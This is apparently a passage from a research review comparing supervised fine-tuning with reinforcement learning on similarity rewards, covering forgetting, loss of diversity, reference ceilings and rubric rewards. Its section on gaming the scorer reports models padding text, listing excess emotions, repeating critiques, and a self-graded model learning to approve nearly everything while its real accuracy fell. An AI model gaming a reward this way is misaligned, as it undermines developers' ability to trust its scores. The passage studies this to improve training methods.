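With a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the pretrained model, the optimum would be the SFT model itself, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem. But Zhang and colleagues use weights of 0.2 or 0.5, which exaggerate whatever SFT changed, so the optimum extrapolates from the references more than it imitates them faithfully. At 0.5, for example, if SFT doubled the likelihood of one answer relative to another, the optimum would at least quadruple it.

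The PPO stage raised Mistral-7B's average over four benchmarks from 29.96 after SFT to 32.43, while extending SFT from two passes to about six lowered the average to 24.22. On Llama-3-8B, PPO raised accuracy at following checkable instructions from 28.4% to 41.5%, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions with step-by-step reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%. The PPO stage also used prompts from UltraFeedback, another collection, and SFT had no references for these prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave SFT 9,000 references for such prompts, PPO no longer improved the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate on either model, although it still improved instruction following and maths.

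*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes the most recent method, a form of adversarial imitation with a very simple discriminator. The discriminator uses only eight features of each answer: helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from another language model, the mix of topics, and length. Training periodically refits the discriminator to tell the references from the model's latest answers. The reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's probability that the answer is a reference.

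Despite the title, the references come from language models, mostly GPT-5.1 writing for either adults or children. Another model judged the trained models' answers against those of the starting model. The win rates exclude ties:

| Starting model and references | SFT | Learned reward | SFT, then learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 from GPT-5.1 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 500 from GPT-5.1 | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
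| Gemma 3 4B, 4,000 from GPT-5.1 | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 from DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

The learned reward improved on SFT in every row when it was used after SFT. By itself, it did clearly worse than SFT in the first row and clearly better in the last. However, the ratings add outside information. In the first row's setting, maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings with no discriminator reached 72.4% without SFT, about the same as the learned reward. After SFT, maximising the ratings reached 73.8%, below the learned reward, so the references did contribute something beyond the ratings there. With Gemma, maximising the ratings after SFT reached 75.9%, far above the learned reward's 61.8%.

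Refitting the discriminator has a similar effect to EBFT's diversity term, because the reward changes when the model overshoots. When the discriminator was fitted only once, the SFT-trained Qwen model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, because the fixed reward was higher for longer answers, and the win rate was only 58.1%. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the fixed discriminator did almost as well as the refitted one, with a win rate of 83.7% against 84.6%.

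They also measured how far the model's answers were from the references on the eight features. When Qwen trained on the learned reward without SFT, this distance fell by 69% with the GPT-5.1 references and by 78% with the DeepSeek ones. For Gemma it fell by only 10%. When training started from an SFT checkpoint, the distance grew. The RL stage raised the SFT model's win rate with the judge from 79.0% to 85.8%, even though, by this measure, it moved the model away from the references.

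## Do the two methods damage a model in the same way?

Training that improves a model at one task can make it worse at others, narrow the range of its answers, or teach it unwanted habits. If reinforcement learning on similarity were only a noisy form of SFT, we would expect it to do the same damage as SFT.

### Forgetting

Two papers from 2025 found much more catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, after SFT than after reinforcement learning. In both papers, the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers rather than similarity to a reference.

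In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs had a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For maths and chemistry, the SFT references were correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks. As the new task improved, the older scores hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on maths.

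Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, used Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and took correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as references. The table gives the gain on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points. Countdown asks the model to reach a target number by combining given numbers:

| Model and new task | SFT | GRPO |
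|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

SFT also made the Llama model worse at ordinary conversation. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 41.6% before training on Countdown, 42.0% after GRPO and 0.0% after SFT.

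Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far training moves the model. They measured the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model on prompts from the new task. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images of digits, and 71% in their language models. The toy task accepted any even digit as the label for an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the starting model's own predictions, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So forgetting depends more on the choice of texts to imitate than on the SFT loss itself. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result in language models, where SFT on texts by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model.

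Both 2025 papers conclude that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own samples. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, a policy gradient method that ignored wrong answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method trained on a fixed set of good and bad answers behaved like SFT. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty usually made little difference. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting when the starting model wrote them all, but very little when the current model wrote new ones before each pass.

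The link with KL divergence is less certain. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model that kept more of its earlier abilities after reinforcement learning than after SFT, even though reinforcement learning led to a larger KL divergence.

### A lower learning rate for SFT

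Models may also forget more under SFT because developers set the learning rate too high. Chen and colleagues tried a rate ten times lower for SFT on the model's own answers. The model forgot less, but didn't reach the same score on the new task even after ten passes through the data.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, lowered the batch size as well, so that SFT made more updates in the same two passes. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, again measuring the gain on the new task and the change elsewhere:

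| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, lower rate and batch size | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

On the larger model, most of SFT's extra forgetting disappears, but its gain on IFEval also shrinks slightly. On the smaller model, GRPO still causes less forgetting. The original SFT rate for the larger model, 5 × 10⁻⁵, comes from Chen and colleagues' released script and is ten times the rate Joshi and colleagues used for GRPO. Chen and colleagues' paper lists 5 × 10⁻⁶ for that model. The comparison now slightly favours SFT, because Joshi and colleagues chose SFT's settings for good retention and ran GRPO with only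 one configuration per row.

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) had already reported that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the damage at a similar score on the new task. However, Shenfeld and colleagues tested low rates and small batches, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain all of their result. A low rate might also just postpone the damage. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) points out that training at a low rate would reach the same KL divergence after enough steps. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, though, a third pass at a low rate barely affected retention.

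Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that can see the reference. With settings chosen for both learning the new task and retaining old abilities, the two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, the on-policy method gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. The on-policy method also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. So training on the model's own outputs seems to protect it somewhat, but much less than the 2025 comparisons suggest.

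### Why similarity rewards may lose this protection

Shenfeld and colleagues' theory depends on the reward being either 0 or 1. They show that a policy-gradient step moves the model towards its own distribution multiplied by the reward. If every round of training fully reached this target, the model after $k$ rounds would be

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, R(y)^k$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, $R^k$ is the same as $R$. The first round removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, and later rounds change nothing. The first round makes the smallest change, in KL divergence, that makes the model always correct.

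With a graded similarity score, the powers keep changing the model. In the herb example, the compromise D scores highest on average but starts at a probability of 0.05. It becomes the most probable answer in round 18 and reaches 99% in round 63. A model that always writes D has a KL divergence of 3.0 from the starting model. SFT's optimum, which reproduces the references' proportions, has a divergence of 0.05. A correctness reward that accepted all four answers would leave the model unchanged.

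By this argument, a plain similarity reward should eventually cause more forgetting than SFT. The example favors SFT, because the starting model already writes almost the same mixture as the references. If each prompt has one reference and there is no KL penalty, both methods end at that reference, so their divergence is equal. In either case, the theorem gives no reason to expect similarity rewards to protect against forgetting at the optimum. Any protection would have to come from a KL penalty, early stopping, or the slow path that on-policy training takes.

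The best evidence about similarity rewards still comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that exam scores held up better after training with these rewards than after SFT. But they used a much higher learning rate for SFT, and Joshi and colleagues found that such differences matter. Exam scores may also miss some damage. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require written answers, such as coding and following instructions, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

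### Loss of variety

In theory, SFT keeps the diversity of the references, while a similarity reward with a single best output removes it, but in practice SFT also narrows a model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked several models through training. On school maths problems, one reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the original model's diversity, the largest loss from any single stage other than SFT. That stage rewarded correct answers rather than similarity to references, so the result shows only that SFT is a poor standard for preserving diversity.

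This is consistent with the theory, because SFT copies the variety of the references, and the starting model may have more variety than they do. If one model wrote all the references in one style, SFT teaches that style. A similarity reward can remove even the variety that the references contain.

Jiang and colleagues saw no such loss, but they used Self-BLEU, which counts only shared runs of words. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* describes one series of models whose creative writing became more varied in wording during training (from 0.23 to 0.80 on one measure) but less varied in meaning (from 0.54 to 0.20 on a measure based on embeddings). The same could have happened to Jiang and colleagues' models without affecting Self-BLEU much.

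Jelassi and colleagues' BLEU-trained translation model gained little from best-of-16 sampling, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. A better test would use several references per prompt and compare the range of meanings in the references with the range in each model's answers.

### Gaming the scorer

A similarity reward can also teach a model to write texts that score well without being good. The model has no access to the reference while it writes, so on new prompts it can only use tricks that raise the score against many references, such as adding common words, matching the usual length or staying vague.

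Rollout A from the bread example, "Yeast turns sugar into gas that lifts the dough", has a BLEU score of 0.48. Adding ", and the" to the end raises the score to 0.52, even though it leaves the sentence unfinished. The score rises because "and the", a common phrase, occurs in the reference, and because the extra words remove the brevity penalty. Adding "of course" instead lowers the score slightly, to 0.47, so BLEU doesn't reward all padding. Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-trained summaries had the same kind of cut-off ending.

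Scorers based mainly on recall are easier to exploit because they don't penalise extra material. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a recording, rewarding it for matching the reference's emotion words. The metric ignored synonyms, so adding words could only help, and the model wrote long lists of emotions. The remedy was a length penalty. One version multiplies the reward by the length of the reference list divided by the length of the model's list, so a list four times as long as the reference gets a quarter of the reward.

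Penalising extra material doesn't always solve the problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was trained to write critiques that resembled human ones, and a second model judged the similarity. When the reward was recall, the trained model wrote far too many critiques and did worse on benchmarks. With F1, which combines precision and recall, it eventually began to repeat identical critiques. The similarity reward kept rising while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

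Embedding rewards encourage vague answers. Suppose four answers seem equally likely to match the reference, and the cosine between any two of them is 0.6. If the model commits to one, it scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0.6 otherwise, averaging 0.70. A vague text whose vector points in the mean direction of the four would score $\sqrt{0.70}$, or 0.84, whichever answer the reference gives, so the model would learn to avoid specifics whenever it was unsure.

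A wrong answer can also score nearly full marks when the reward uses embeddings. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) compared several measures of how closely two instructions match and found that word overlap worked better than embeddings, partly because "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings. However, *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) credits scorers that measure meaning with greatly reducing the disfluent text that earlier word-matching rewards had produced. Embeddings therefore seem to reward disfluent text less than word matching does, but they can still reward factual errors.

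*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used a language model as judge to check the effect of training with BERTScore. The trained model had to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations, and it learned from pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring reconstructions. Training on about 18,000 pairs selected by BERTScore hardly changed the model's BERTScore and slightly lowered the judge's scores for gist and detail. Training on pairs selected by the judge's own scores substantially improved both gist and detail, although BERTScore went down. BERTScore was therefore a poor guide to whether a reconstruction kept the information in the source. The model hadn't gamed BERTScore, since the score didn't rise. The training method was DPO on fixed samples, so reinforcement learning might behave differently.

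A similarity reward does not always lead to gaming. Chang and colleagues' BLEU-trained models improved according to a language-model judge, and Wang and colleagues reported stable training even without their repetition penalty. But both used fairly short runs, and the critique-writing model began repeating itself only late in training.

SFT gives the model no score to exploit, and its faults come from the references. If one in ten references contained the false claim that yeast turns gas into sugar, an SFT model at its optimum would repeat it one time in ten. Reinforcement learning can instead give a model habits that the references lack, such as the "Certainly!" that Chang and colleagues' Qwen models picked up from training with BLEU as the reward.

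## Is the reference a ceiling on quality?

References can contain mistakes, and a similarity reward counts those mistakes as part of the target. Suppose the prompt is "Is a spider an insect?" and the reference is "Yes, a spider is an insect with eight legs." The number of legs is right, but spiders are arachnids. Here are the scores of four possible rollouts, the first of which copies the reference:

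| Rollout | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a spider is an insect with eight legs." | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Yes, a spider is an insect with six legs." | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| "No, a spider is an arachnid with eight legs." | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| "No. Spiders are arachnids, which have eight legs, while insects have six." | 0.00 | 0.19 |

No answer, however good, can score higher than the copy of the reference, because differences from the reference lower the reward whether they are mistakes or corrections. The third rollout changes only the two words that need changing and loses more than half of the BLEU score, while the second adds a new mistake and loses only a quarter. The fourth is the most informative and gets the lowest scores.

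The reference sets a ceiling on the score, but it limits quality only once the model's answers are so good that most of their remaining differences from the reference are improvements. SFT has the same limit on this prompt, since its optimum is also a copy of the reference.

### Far below the ceiling

In practice, even good answers have BLEU scores far below 1. Chang and colleagues cite a request for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The better of two answers scored only 0.18, helped by its headings and the figure of 6.1 billion, and the other scored 0.10. When scores are this low, ranking ordinary answers sensibly matters far more than which text would get a perfect score.

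They tested this on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The table shows how often each method picked the answer that people preferred:

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 60.9% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
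| BLEU, five references by different strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives the last figure as 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its experiment section, so BLEU with five references trails the larger reward model by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. BLEU combined with a reward model agreed with people more often than either did alone, which suggests that the reference contains information that the reward model doesn't capture.

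The choice of model to write the references clearly matters. With references from a model of half a billion parameters, BLEU did worse than picking the longer answer. Gemini's references did worse than Claude's, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. But the test provides little evidence about answers that are better than their references. The Chatbot Arena answers date from 2023, and most of the strong references come from models released in 2025, so the references were probably better than most of the answers.

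### When the answers overtake the references

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as references. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, then used reinforcement learning to maximise its score rather than similarity to the references. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only with supervised fine-tuning. After a correction for its longer summaries, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback was still preferred to the references about 65% of the time.

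ROUGE became less useful as the summaries improved. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their SFT models, ROUGE matched people's preferences about 57% of the time. For pairs from the model trained with human feedback, whose summaries people preferred to the references, that fell to about 50%, which is chance level. Those pairs may have been harder to tell apart, but the reward model still matched people's preferences on 62% of them. We would expect this if similarity to a reference stops being informative once the model writes better than the reference's author.

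They also used each measure to pick the best of a growing number of samples. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model. Very strong optimisation against a reward model also eventually produced summaries that people liked less. But a reward model, unlike ROUGE, can score a summary higher than the reference.

Reinforcement learning can train a model to produce better outputs than its references when the reward comes from new human judgments. A similarity reward doesn't have this advantage because it uses no such judgments. SFT can also do better than its references if they are poor enough. In one collection of news articles, people preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. An SFT model trained on those references and sampled at a low temperature also wrote better summaries than the references.

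### Mistakes that cancel out

An SFT model can beat its references because different writers often make different mistakes. Suppose an answer should contain ten facts, each writer gets each fact right 80% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. Then only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the references get all ten facts right. A model that samples from its learned distribution also gets all ten right only about 11% of the time. But if it always chooses the most probable version of each fact, it gets all ten right every time.

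*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when a model can outperform the best of the experts it imitates. The analysis assumes unlimited data, with an equal share from each expert. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model's distribution is the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected quality is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's. Low-temperature sampling beats the best expert exactly when the model's most probable choice does. This happens, for instance, if one expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, or if several experts each know a different area and guess elsewhere.

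Zhang and colleagues tested this by training 50-million-parameter transformers on records of online chess games, using only next-token prediction. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third was no stronger than the best players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that weak players make varied blunders that cancel out, whereas players rated near 1500 have more mistakes in common. In positions that occurred often enough to check, the moves in the third model's data were the least varied.

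Low temperature helped mainly in a few positions. It raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The paper describes this as the removal of errors and does not claim evidence that the model found ideas beyond a human expert's reach. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call it skill denoising and distinguish it from two other ways a model can surpass its sources, skill selection and skill generalization. Their experiments with simulated experts also suggest that surpassing the sources requires diverse data.

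A similarity reward can cancel mistakes in the same way. In the example with ten facts, the right version of each fact matches 80% of the references, so the consensus output is right about all ten. Without a KL penalty, a model at this optimum writes the consensus output even at a temperature of 1, while the SFT model needs a low temperature to do so. Many comparisons, including the main one by Chang and colleagues, remove this difference by using greedy decoding for both models. Neither method can correct a mistake that most writers share, so if 60% of the references said that spiders are insects, both models would learn to say so.

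The number of references per prompt doesn't settle the matter either, because its effect depends on how the scorer combines them. Five references make BLEU more tolerant of different wordings, but a false phrase still earns credit even if only one of the five writers used it.

### What the starting model already knows

The starting model may also be right where the reference is wrong. Suppose it answers "No" to the question about spiders and gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.001. SFT pushes it towards "Yes" every time it trains on the flawed reference. RL with a BLEU reward trains on rollouts sampled from the model, where "Yes" would hardly ever appear, so the model would mostly learn to phrase its correct answer more like the reference.

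With enough training, the model would still end up copying the references. In a run of ordinary length, however, it could adopt their format and style while keeping its own factual content. This would protect it from errors in the references, but it would equally keep the model from learning correct facts to which it assigns low probability.

Reinforcement learning isn't the only method that preserves the model's own knowledge. SFT on the model's own best-scoring samples does too, because the model trains only on texts it would write. Even ordinary SFT preserves more of the model's abilities at a low learning rate, as the work on forgetting showed. Any method that learns from many writers can therefore use averaging to get past the ceiling. Keeping the model's own knowledge, another way past it, depends mostly on making small changes and training on the model's own samples.

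### Stronger writers and better models

Chang and colleagues tested whether better references produce better models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU on 1,000 hard prompts, changing only the references. The untrained model's average on the four benchmarks was 34.3:

| References | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Original references from Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
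| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Across the five single writers, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with people and the trained model's score was 0.34. The paper calls this moderately strong, but it doesn't show a clear relationship, because with only five data points a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

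Gemini ranked highest on Chatbot Arena among the reference writers, but the model learned almost nothing from its references. Length is again the likely reason, since Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and the model could write no more than 512 during training. If word counts scale with token counts, the brevity penalty alone would limit a 512-token rollout to a score of about 0.73 against a reference of average length. The original references, nearly half of them written by people, gave the best results, better even than the set of five that combined them with four others.

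The same results allow a rough test of whether a model can beat the writer of its references, although the paper doesn't make this comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself averages 40.1 on these benchmarks, and the Qwen model that learned from its references averages 41.9:

| | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v1 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the writer | 65.7 | 24.9 | 5.8 | 64.2 |
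| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on its references | 68.7 | 23.9 | 11.9 | 63.2 |

The student beats the model that wrote the references on two benchmarks and narrowly loses on the other two, so that model was not a strict ceiling. This is most likely because Qwen was the more capable model to begin with, since Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of it averages 51.2. Nobody trained Qwen with SFT on the same Llama references, so we can't tell whether BLEU contributed to this result.

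### References as a guide for a judge

A developer can also show the reference to a language model that judges the rollouts. The judge may then notice that an answer is correct in different words, or even better than the reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, compared two ways of instructing such a judge. One prompt asked which of two answers was closer to the reference. The other asked which answer followed the instruction better, with the reference as an example of success and a check on facts. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people when GPT-4o wrote the references:

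| Instruction | 11 weaker judges, average | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Pick the answer closer to the reference | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| Use the reference as a guide | 79.1% | 87.6% |

For judges weaker than the reference's writer, even simply matching answers to the reference worked better than having no reference. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, matching made it less accurate than having none, while using the reference as a guide still helped slightly. Matching therefore seems to do harm once the judge is as capable as the reference's writer. Frontier judges did benefit from references that people had corrected by hand.

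Shi and colleagues then used these judgments for training. They applied SFT to 60,000 references by DeepSeek-V3, sampled five answers per prompt from the SFT model, and trained it with DPO on the best and worst of the five. The SFT model itself was the judge. They also ranked the samples by ROUGE and BERTScore, which makes this a test of similarity scores too, although DPO on fixed samples is not a policy gradient. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard gave these results:

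| | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO, judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
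| DeepSeek-V3, the writer | 84.8 | 94.9 | 84.8 | 94.9 |

Training on similarity scores improved the model by 2 to 11 points, even though it had already trained on the same references for two passes. Using a judge given the reference improved it more, but most of that advantage over SFT came from the judging. The reference added between 2.3 and 5.6 points over the same judge without one.

No model reached the score of DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references. This doesn't show that the references limited the students, because both are far less capable than DeepSeek-V3 and stayed well below the level where a ceiling would matter. The writer's quality did affect the results on AlpacaEval, where the Llama model scored 44.4 after the full procedure with references by the weaker GPT-4o-mini, instead of 73.1. Its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. Much of the loss on AlpacaEval probably came from the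 SFT stage, since the score also fell, from 67.5 to 42.6, when the judge saw no references.

The judge's instructions can also bring back part of the ceiling. The prompt that worked best tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. It also tells the judge to check facts against the reference, so the corrected answer about spiders might still lose to the copy.

### Rubrics

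A rubric replaces the reference with a list of criteria, and the reward is usually the share of them that an answer meets. Many texts can then get full marks, and an answer loses nothing by being clearer or more complete than the reference. The keyword reward by Jiang and colleagues also checks selected points, but does so by matching the reference's words. But a rubric drawn from a flawed reference can keep its errors. For the example above, "Says that a spider is an insect" would be a natural criterion.

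*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a case where references were poor targets for imitation. The task was to write research plans, with reference solutions that a language model had extracted from published papers. These solutions were vague and left out important details, but they scored higher than the plans of the 4-billion-parameter starting model. Even so, SFT on them made the model's plans worse. The model copied their style, down to the first word, and began to ignore explicit requirements in the prompt. GRPO, with a separate rubric for each research goal and the starting model as grader, raised the score from 12.0 to 21.7. The grader could also see the reference solution, and results were slightly worse without it.

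Criteria can also come from the prompt alone, which removes the reference and its ceiling. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to turn each prompt into a checklist and a second to judge every item. Averaging $K$ independent yes-or-no judgments limits the variance of the reward to $1/(4K)$, so ten items lower the maximum from 0.25 to 0.025. The drawback is that an incomplete answer earns partial credit. Checklist rewards raised accuracy on IFEval by up to 11.1 points.

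Quality then depends on the judge. When Dash and colleagues let the model grade its own answers without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything. Its accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while its reward rose. The standard set by a fixed reference can't loosen in this way during training.
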